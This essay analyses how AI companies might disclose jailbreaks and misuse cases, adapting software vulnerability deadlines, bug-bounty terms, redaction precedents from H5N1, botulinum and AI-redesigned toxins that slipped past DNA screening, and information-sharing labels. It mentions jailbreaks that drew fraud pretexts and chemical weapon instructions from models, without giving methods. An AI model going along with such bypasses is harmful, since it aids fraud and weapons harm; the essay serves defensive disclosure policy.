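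These are Project Zero's own numbers, with no comparison group, and the team acknowledges that some makers dealt with its reports before other people's. However, independent evidence is consistent with Project Zero's numbers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

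The main objection to full disclosure is that it tells attackers about a flaw before it is fixed. Makers whom Project Zero consulted in 2026 also objected that short deadlines could push them to fix a publicised flaw before a more serious one, and that a maker with no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero decided to shorten its limit in stages because of these concerns.

Project Zero has answered the main objection by arguing that one flaw is rarely enough. An attacker usually has to combine it with others and do a lot of programming to turn the proof-of-concept code into a real attack, and anyone who can do that could probably find a different flaw. This defence doesn't work for jailbreaks, because a fraudster with a level 5 account of a pretext can paste it into a chat window without needing a second flaw.

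### What happens to attacks after publication

Several research groups have measured what attackers do when a flaw becomes public. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When finders had published a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) also found that full disclosure led to earlier and more widespread attacks, but found no effect on total volume. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once, possibly because attackers took advantage of busy defenders.

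Fixes can also attract attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a fix, and published flaws with one. On average, the flaws with a fix attracted the most attacks. Releasing a fix for a previously secret flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, which then faded. Attackers probably study the fix to learn what was wrong, then look for users who haven't installed it.

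The closest parallel to a misuse case is a software flaw that attackers were using before anyone published it. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched download records from 11 million computers and identified 18 such flaws. Attackers had secretly exploited them for an average of 312 days. After publication, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, though the typical increase may be far smaller. Still, the finding is a strong reason not to assume that a method has done most of its damage because one attacker already has it.

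All this research concerns software flaws and predates modern language models. On balance, it suggests that publication leads to earlier attacks by more attackers, even when the total number of attacks doesn't change. An author can avoid much of that harm by waiting to publish until after a fix, if the fix reaches everyone who needs it.

### How AI has shortened the time available

Attackers used to need days or weeks to work out a flaw from its fix. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that they need no time. Project Zero has therefore stopped waiting 30 days after a fix to publish the details, since the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy. In May 2026, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported on the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who argues that the assumptions behind the 90-day limit no longer hold, including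 the assumption that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who has.

Anthropic also sees more cases in which two parties independently find the same flaw. If one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, so it is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Neither Anthropic nor Project Zero gave a rate for such rediscoveries in its announcement, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days is the right period.

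Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It adopted its new rule partly to let software handle the dates.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws need a shorter deadline. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix them because these flaws can do more damage. Silvanovich of Project Zero replies that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Both points are true, but expected harm depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage, so Anthropic's approach makes more sense when makers can't fix everything at once.

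### What carries over to jailbreaks

A jailbreak arguably meets the ISO/IEC definition of a vulnerability, which is behaviour of a product or service that violates an explicit or implicit security policy, because it gets a model to answer forbidden requests. In July, NSA (2026) published guidance on vulnerability disclosure with the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Japan and the Netherlands. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) notes that the guidance covers online service providers as well as software makers. But the reasons for setting time limits on the disclosure of software vulnerabilities apply only partly to jailbreaks.

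Users of a hosted model don't install fixes, so attackers have no patch to analyze. They can send requests to see which ones the model now refuses, but they can't compare the old and new versions on their own computers. Project Zero publishes soon after a fix partly because the fix itself reveals the flaw. A company that fixes its own hosted model can keep the mechanism secret for longer and still get some protection from doing so.

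The harder problem is deciding when the model counts as fixed. Project Zero often had to contact software makers several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and it no longer bases its publication dates on whether they agree. For a jailbreak, there may be no yes-or-no answer. Suppose the company trains its model to refuse the fraud group's pretext, and the original wording now works 2% of the time. If a reworded version still works 20% of the time, readers could learn from a level 3 account what to reword. The company should measure how often the jailbreak works in new versions that the people who built the fix have not seen, and decide in advance what rate is low enough.

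A fixed publication date is therefore riskier for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. The date can arrive while the easy variants of the jailbreak still work, or when the weakness comes from something so basic to the model that no fix is likely soon. But if the company waits for a perfect fix, it might never publish. It can avoid both problems by publishing on a set date and using the test results to decide how much to explain.

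When one method works on several companies' models, the company that discovers it can't set the publication date alone. NIST advises anyone whose product shares a flaw with another to coordinate the timing of their advisories. In software, a shared flaw is often visible because two products may contain the same code. Two models from different companies share no code that an outsider can inspect, so somebody has to test them. The company that found the method may not be able to do this itself, because probing another developer's model for harmful answers can break that developer's rules, but it can send the method to the other developer and ask it to run the test.

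In a misuse case, an attacker is already using the method, and in software that would shorten the disclosure deadline to seven days. The short deadline makes sense when users can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable server, but a company with a hosted model can ban the attacker immediately without telling anyone how the bypass worked. The seven-day rule is a good reason to warn other developers and possible victims within a week, but not to publish the mechanism that quickly.

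NIST's advice on government systems fits a company with a hosted model more closely. NIST suggests that publication is probably unnecessary if staff have fixed the system and found no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. A jailbreak that a company's own testers found and fixed would often meet this condition, but a misuse case never does, because somebody exploited the weakness. The public therefore has a claim to at least a level 1 account of any misuse case.

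Someone other than the maker usually finds a software flaw, and the finder's deadline for publishing puts pressure on the maker to fix it. In a misuse case, the company that discovers the bypass usually also has to fix it, so nobody outside is waiting to publish, and there is no deadline unless the company sets one.

### Where people can report jailbreaks

A company that suspects a competitor's model is vulnerable needs a contact at that competitor to report it to. Outside researchers have needed such contacts for years, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe from experience how poorly developers provide them. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers.

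OpenAI and Anthropic run private bounty programmes for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already resolved, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither set of terms clearly allows participants to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. People who find biology jailbreaks in Claude through Anthropic's bounty can't publish them without its consent, whereas Anthropic gives other organisations 30 or 45 days before it publishes flaws in their software.

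Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers have a reason for secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm. A report of a successful jailbreak may also contain the model's answer, and instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the company has fixed the model. That justifies keeping the answers secret permanently, but it's a weak argument for never letting anyone say that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. On the five-level scale, this would probably allow level 2 and some level 3 accounts.

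NDAs may also deter capable people from taking part. CERT/CC advises people who find vulnerabilities to consider the legal implications of an NDA before they report anything. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one who worked on related problems thought an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many good researchers stayed away. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could lead people to sell jailbreaks on a black market.

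Anthropic takes a more open approach to cyber jailbreaks. Researchers can submit jailbreaks they find in Fable 5 through its programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without an NDA. Participants can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure after the government's intervention over Fable 5. They may be right, but cyber jailbreaks also suit open reporting better because defenders can often fix the software flaws that a jailbroken model finds.

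Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google may still be right that such blocks leave the underlying weakness in place. But its argument is a better reason for not promising a fix by a certain date than for providing no address for reports. The feedback buttons have no place to describe how a jailbreak works, and users can't find out what happened to their report.

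SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025, with evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars raised a similar possibility in 2024, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether that fear explains a particular unanswered email.

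In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that gives finders another way to report AI flaws by sending their reports to CERT/CC for coordination. CERT/CC already has contacts and rules, but AI developers have to choose to cooperate. It can also decline a case, and its 45-day limit may be too rigid for a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix.

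Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round, verify submitters' identities, and grade every jailbreak by the same criteria. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a developer-financed fund, and publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix its models.

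The statistics would put pressure on slow developers without revealing any methods, which is probably the proposal's greatest advantage. Its greatest risk is a leak, because a clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks in one place and send them to several recipients. Checking the identity of submitters would not stop a careless recipient from leaking them. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen embargoed sharing lead to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Without a clearinghouse, however, every finder would contact every developer separately, which would involve just as many recipients and allow less control over how they store what they receive.

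### A timetable for a misuse report

The software rules can be adapted to the fraud case. The days below count from the moment investigators confirm that the pretext worked.

| Day | What the company does | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Bans the accounts, saves the evidence and reproduces the bypass | Nothing |
| By 7 | Warns other developers and people in immediate danger | A level 1 notice, if the public needs to act |
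| 15 | Asks a coordinator to contact developers who haven't replied | Nothing new |
| 30–38 | Tests its fix on new variants and sends the draft to affected developers | Nothing new |
| 45 | Collects each developer's test results | Level 3 if the fixes hold, otherwise level 2 |
| 75 | Decides again about anything it held back | Level 3, or a statement that it is still withholding the mechanism |

The one-week warning follows the rule for software flaws under attack, and contacting a coordinator on day 15 follows Anthropic's new policy. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes sending the maker a draft one or two weeks before publication, which gives the maker time to spot a sentence that reveals too much. The 45-day limit is CERT/CC's, and the extra 30 days match what Anthropic is now giving makers who missed its deadline.

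In the fraud case, delaying publication loses little of its benefit. If the $50,000 of harm that other developers could prevent would otherwise occur evenly over a year, waiting six weeks costs about $6,000 of that benefit, or just over $1,000 if the company has already warned four of the five developers privately. If the fix cuts the $40,000 of harm expected from a level 3 account by the same factor of fifteen as before, publishing on day 45 causes less than $3,000 of harm. The wait is clearly worthwhile unless the method is already spreading. If somebody else publishes the method during the embargo, the company should follow Project Zero's example and release its own account early, since defenders then need the explanation more than attackers do.

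The hardest decision comes when the company has fixed its own model and another developer hasn't. On day 45 the company should publish at level 2 and leave out the mechanism. If the other developer explains what it is doing and when it expects to finish, 30 more days is a reasonable extension. If it hasn't replied to the company or the coordinator, the company still has little to gain from publishing the mechanism that day, because doing so would put more pressure on the developer but also put the people the fraudsters target at greater risk.

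Someone who had found a software flaw would publish everything by day 75. A company reporting misuse can apply milder pressure by announcing that the other developer has known about a weakness since a certain date and has not confirmed a fix, much as Project Zero lists unfixed flaws. Naming the developer will draw some attackers to its model, but they would still have to find the method. Publishing the mechanism without the name protects users less, because attackers with automated tools can try it on every major model in an afternoon.

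Whether to publish the mechanism as well depends on which defenders could still use it. While another model is still vulnerable, a level 3 account might cause $20,000 of harm, a third of the figure for the full pretext. If only the fifth large developer can still act on the account, the remaining benefit is $10,000, so the company should keep waiting. If the twenty small companies with open-weight models could also use it, the benefit rises to $30,000, and the company should publish at level 3 on day 75, after giving the unresponsive developer the exact date.

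If the pretext instead helped people obtain biological weapons, the company should stay at level 2 or below even after day 75. Missing the deadline makes the other developer look bad, but it would not reduce the harm if the method spread. The company should take the matter to a government that can put pressure on the developer, and state publicly how long it has been waiting.

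## What dual-use research teaches about dangers that cannot be fixed

An embargo gives someone time to fix a flaw, so it achieves little when nobody expects a fix. A biologist who discovers how a virus could spread more easily can't patch it, and a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Scientists, journal editors and governments have therefore had to decide what to do with findings that could stay dangerous indefinitely. Journals published two bird flu papers in full in 2012, a report on a toxin without its gene sequence in 2013, and a paper on DNA screening with restricted access to its data in 2025.

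### Information hazards and the balance between attack and defence

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies this definition to biology. The kinds Bostrom distinguishes include specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen, and general ideas without any details. Drawing attention to something already public can also add to the danger. Lewis and colleagues mention that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

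In a misuse report, hazardous data would mostly appear at levels 4 and 5, and hazardous ideas at levels 2 and 3. A level 1 account can still draw attention to a kind of misuse that other people hadn't considered.

Lewis and colleagues also compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle. A published piece is less dangerous if many other pieces are still unknown, and the most dangerous piece is the hardest to find. When it's unclear how dangerous a piece is, they usually recommend caution, because underestimating a serious hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

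Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. Attackers gain if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Defenders gain if they learn something new, if a good defence is possible, and if they can spread it easily. Software flaws largely meet the defenders' conditions, which explains much of the enthusiasm for disclosure in computer security, but dangers in other fields meet them much less well.

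| What someone might publish | Available defence | Difficulty of spreading it |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Low, because many programs update automatically |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up master keys | High, because owners have to change the locks by hand |
| How to make a dangerous virus | A vaccine or drug for some viruses, none for others | Depends on the treatment |
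| How to enrich uranium | Very little | The knowledge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker |

Readers of moderate skill gain the most because they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its boundaries depend on what an author publishes. An insight helps highly skilled readers who had narrowly missed it, while finished code helps people who could never have written it.

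Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, they all publish. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers had been borrowing arguments for openness from computer security. They think those arguments are weaker for AI, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People trust familiar voices for good reasons, and no software patch can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure any attacks, so it is more useful for identifying what to check than for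 settling a particular case.

### Bird flu: a redaction that nobody could carry out

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

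The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) states that these recommendations were not binding. Under them, the public would have received an account at roughly level 2 on the scale for misuse reports.

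The plan also depended on a second, private version. NIH promised that the government would find a secure way to give the details to people who legitimately needed them, such as scientists monitoring flu outbreaks. The journal editors would consider printing redacted papers only if such a system existed, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

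Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the redacted details of the H5N1 papers. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 had offered only open publication or classification. Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in February 2012, and The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reproduces its conclusions. Participants thought that national and international laws made it too hard to set up a sharing system quickly, and that public health needs were too urgent to wait. They ruled out redaction for these two papers, though they thought the world might need a sharing system later.

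Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, was disappointed. He told the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the board had hoped publishing the redacted papers quickly would encourage policy makers to strengthen defences against flu.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. By then, one author had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, but not when the animals caught it through the air. New field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The board also worried that withholding the details would damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of 12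 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific revisions.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted its benefits, because existing monitoring could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

In *One Study, Two Paths*, the geneticist Ken Berns, a board member, explained the reversal more bluntly: the board "couldn’t make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. This probably mattered as much as the new evidence. Without a way to share the details privately, members who saw both a danger and a benefit had to choose between giving them to everyone and giving them to almost nobody. The board still described controlled access as a critical need.

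*Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in full on 2 May 2012, and *Science* printed Fouchier's later that year. According to a risk questionnaire published with Kawaoka's paper, an exceptionally competent laboratory could use the paper as the basis for developing a pandemic strain. *Nature*'s editors announced, in a commentary quoted in Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012), that they would not redact papers in the foreseeable future or let a third party send full versions to selected readers. They could not think of a sensible way to choose those readers, and did not expect university laboratories to keep a secret for long. They could still reject a paper outright.

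After the dispute, the US government concentrated on intervening earlier. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a series of policies, starting in March 2012, that require officials to review dangerous experiments before funding them. An AI company that discovers misuse can't intervene that early, because the misuse has already happened. But it can agree on recipients and rules for a private version of its report before it needs one. The officials who dealt with H5N1 had to start designing their system when the papers were already waiting at the journals.

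### Botulinum: a missing gene sequence

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team said that available antitoxins did not work against this type. *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* made an exception to its rules and published two papers about it without the gene sequence. Its editors planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, as the health reporter Branswell wrote in *Scientific American*.

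According to the journal's editorial, quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the authors had received approval for this plan after consulting several government agencies. The US health department later denied this in a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, stating that the government had neither approved the publication nor recommended withholding the sequence.

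Officials had wanted the bacterium so that they could test it against the country's antitoxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). Researchers elsewhere had no more success. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, wanted at least part of the sequence to improve diagnostic tests. He told NPR that Arnon suggested he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

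Once the CDC had the bacterium, its scientists found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. By December 2014 they no longer considered it a new threat, as GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the gene sequence the same month. The journal had been waiting for a treatment, but the full study, which CIDRAP covered in June 2015, found that an antitoxin product already held by the US neutralised the toxin completely.

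The problem the California team found was real, however. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that the team had tested an older and weaker antitoxin. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than the standard types. Caution was reasonable in October 2013 with only the older antitoxin's results, but keeping the bacterium from the people best able to check those results was much harder to justify.

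Keim approved of warning the public while leaving out the dangerous detail, but he thought the team should have given the sequence to qualified researchers under confidentiality agreements. He suggested that in future a third party without a conflict of interest could hold such data, or the authors could commit to releasing it after a set date.

### DNA orders: publishing the finding and restricting the data

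A third case came close to Keim's proposal. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign a known toxin so that its genetic code looked different. They sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When they brought a paper on the work to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

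They then followed what Microsoft calls a "cybersecurity-style response", a procedure much like the one for software flaws. The DNA companies and the makers of screening software learned of the weakness early, and a group from several organisations developed and installed better detection. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop. That delay is far longer than any usual software embargo. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported that the updated screening still missed a small fraction of the redesigned sequences.

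The makers of the screening software could repair it, but even a perfect update would have left the redesigned toxins dangerous in the hands of anyone who could get DNA made without screening. The researchers therefore published the finding but withheld some of the data and code behind it.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access to the rest. It divides the material into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries to the most sensitive data and software. Applicants have to state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can lift restrictions if the danger falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

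The US government could not find a system like this in 2012. IBBIS had an easier task, because it needed rules for one project rather than a policy that governments around the world would accept. The authors also had two years to prepare, while the journals wanted an answer on H5N1 within months. Such systems are still far from routine. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommended that countries promote tiered access and develop criteria for redaction.

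### Do the objections to redaction hold up?

Critics of redaction argue that it slows down checking, and the botulinum case supports them. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained that nobody could evaluate the claim of a new type without the sequence or the bacterium. For more than a year after publication, the scientific record contained a mistaken warning that the toxin could not be treated.

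But the CDC needed less than a year to correct the record after it received the bacterium. If it had received the bacterium when it first asked, in 2011, the correction could have come before the papers. Most of the delay therefore came from withholding the bacterium from specialists, and only a little from leaving the sequence out of a journal. Similarly, in the H5N1 dispute, a small group with access to the full manuscripts and their authors corrected an important misunderstanding about how deadly the virus was, without any public release.

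Another objection is that gatekeepers favour insiders. Arnon controlled access to a toxin that rival laboratories also wanted to study. A colleague told NPR that Arnon had acted out of conviction, which may well be true, but his rivals had no one to appeal to. IBBIS is a better gatekeeper because it doesn't compete with the applicants. It may still favour insiders somewhat, since a university scientist can prove an affiliation more easily than an independent researcher can. The companies that helped with the repair also knew about the weakness long before the *Science* paper made it public.

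An AI company that decides who can see a bypass is closer to Arnon's position. It holds the only complete file, and many of the people with the best reasons to ask for it work for competitors. An outside body with written criteria would be fairer but would take longer to set up.

Critics say determined readers will rebuild whatever an author leaves out. For H5N1 they were probably right. Two laboratories had independently reached the same general result with well-known techniques, and Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta. Similarly, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, citing fears of misuse, two master's students built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile.

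The missing botulinum sequence was much harder to rebuild. Other scientists eventually worked it out again, but they needed the bacterium. Rummel and Johnson, experts with every reason to try, could not do it without the bacterium. The DNA-screening data falls somewhere in between. A reader skilled with protein-design software could produce new variants, but would not know from the published paper which ones the screening would miss.

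Redaction works best when the missing part depends on something the reader can't get. It works less well for jailbreaks, because a reader needs only a model to practise on and enough patience to rebuild a missing pretext. But this objection to redaction applies only to the most capable readers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that an author should consider the whole population of possible attackers, many of whom would never rebuild what was removed.

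### When a bypass resembles a pathogen recipe

In its November 2012 report, the NSABB listed four attributes of flu research that may justify restricting publication: a risk of substantial harm, harm that could come soon, missing or inadequate countermeasures, and misuse that takes little extra information, skill or material. The board did not require all four, since one can be serious enough to justify restriction by itself.

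Most jailbreaks of hosted models lack the third attribute, because the company can retrain the model, add a classifier or ban the user. But time helps defenders much less when a bypass has certain features.

| Feature of the bypass | More like a software bug | More like a pathogen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Who can repair the model | One company, on its own servers | Nobody, because people have already downloaded copies |
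| Cause of the weakness | A specific gap in a classifier | Behaviour that honest users depend on |
| What remains after a repair | A method that no longer works | Answers that are still dangerous |
| What defenders gain from the details | A test they can run and a gap they can close | Little more than a warning |
| Worst realistic result | Limited losses | Mass casualties |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. The fraud group's pretext exploits trust that honest users rely on, much like the trust in a familiar voice that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. The company can therefore reduce this weakness but probably can't remove it.

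A single case can have features from both columns. Suppose a jailbreak gets a hosted model to explain how to make a biological weapon. The jailbreak resembles a bug, because the company can repair the model, but the explanation is a recipe. The *Science* paper divided its material in the same way, describing a weakness in screening but restricting the toxin designs. Anthropic's biology chapter is broadly consistent with this approach, since it gives more detail about gaps in its safeguards than about the research itself.

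If the fraud pretext also works on downloaded models, it has two features from the right-hand column. But the losses are limited, so the company can keep comparing expected harm with expected benefit. Even a lasting weakness doesn't need to be kept secret indefinitely if it helps attackers very little.

The case for withholding is strongest when a universal jailbreak works on a downloadable model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. Waiting does not make it safe to publish how the jailbreak works, so the company should tie publication to a condition, such as evidence that other models already give the same help without a jailbreak. It should also decide who will check that condition and how often. The journal that withheld the botulinum sequence had a sensible condition for releasing it, but the people who could have shown that the condition was already met did not have the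 bacterium.

The company can still publish a warning about a jailbreak that nobody can fix. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Some experts thought they should never have published. Others, according to Lewis and colleagues, credited the paper with showing that vaccines alone would not be enough and with prompting work on smallpox drugs. A level 1 or 2 account of the jailbreak could similarly lead governments to strengthen defences outside the model, such as DNA order screening.

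## Who gets which version and how to redact the public one

Whoever writes a misuse report can divide the material much as the DNA-screening researchers did theirs, with a full account for affected developers and the authorities, a restricted brief for other trusted defenders, and a public text.

Even the full account should include only the parts of the file that its recipient needs. Another AI developer can test its model with the fraud group's exact wording but has no use for the victims' names. The police need the names and the payment address but have little use for the company's test results. The restricted brief might go to small AI companies, which need to know how the pretext worked, and to banks, which mostly need the payment address and the domains.

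A version that goes to more people should contain less. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking its version before the fix is ready. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 40% with 25. In the fraud example, warning twenty small companies as well as the five large developers would prevent another $20,000 of harm but raise the chance of a leak by 30 percentage points. If the small companies received the exact wording, and a leak did as much harm as publishing it before a fix ($120,000), the extra risk would add $36,000 of expected harm. If they received only a level 3 account, a leak would do $40,000 of harm, and the extra risk would add $12,000. So the company should tell the small companies how the pretext worked and give the exact wording only to the five large developers.

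### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams already label information to show how widely recipients may share it. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2022) from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines version 2.0 of these labels.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in the fraud case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The exact wording, in a first call to another developer |
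| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The wording and test results, once a team has to work on them |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients who need it | The payment address and domains |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not the public | A general warning about resold accounts |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public report |

The strictest sharing label isn't always best for a bypass, because an engineer who receives its wording under TLP:RED can't forward it to the colleague who maintains the classifier.

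TLP:AMBER has the opposite problem. *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of notes on the standard, explains that "clients" are the people who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and that the label includes them by default so that they can protect themselves. This works for a payment address, which a security firm's banking clients can block, but it works badly for a pretext, because few of those clients could repair a model. Under TLP:GREEN, a jailbreak is close to public, because the "community" allowed to see it can include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country.

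### Sharing between companies

The labels control only who sees information. An agreement among large American AI developers also covers what recipients do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement, which all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in frontier models (including jailbreaks), threats (including suspected attackers and indicators), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had already tried a simpler approach, notifying researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

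The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for nine kinds of safety and security work, such as building evaluations, improving detection, and generating training data to close known gaps. A member could use the fraud group's wording to build a test, but presumably could not use it in an advertisement about a rival's weak safeguards.

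Little is public about how much the members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum's May brief says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of items, how quickly they arrived, or an example of a fix. The article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, describes one specific use: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese labs. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum enforces it.

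The fraud case might not qualify. The Forum calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow" and ties it to the most serious risks of frontier AI, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A pretext that gets a model to write to fraud victims is a jailbreak, but it hardly poses a risk on that scale. If the case doesn't qualify, the company may have to contact each developer separately.

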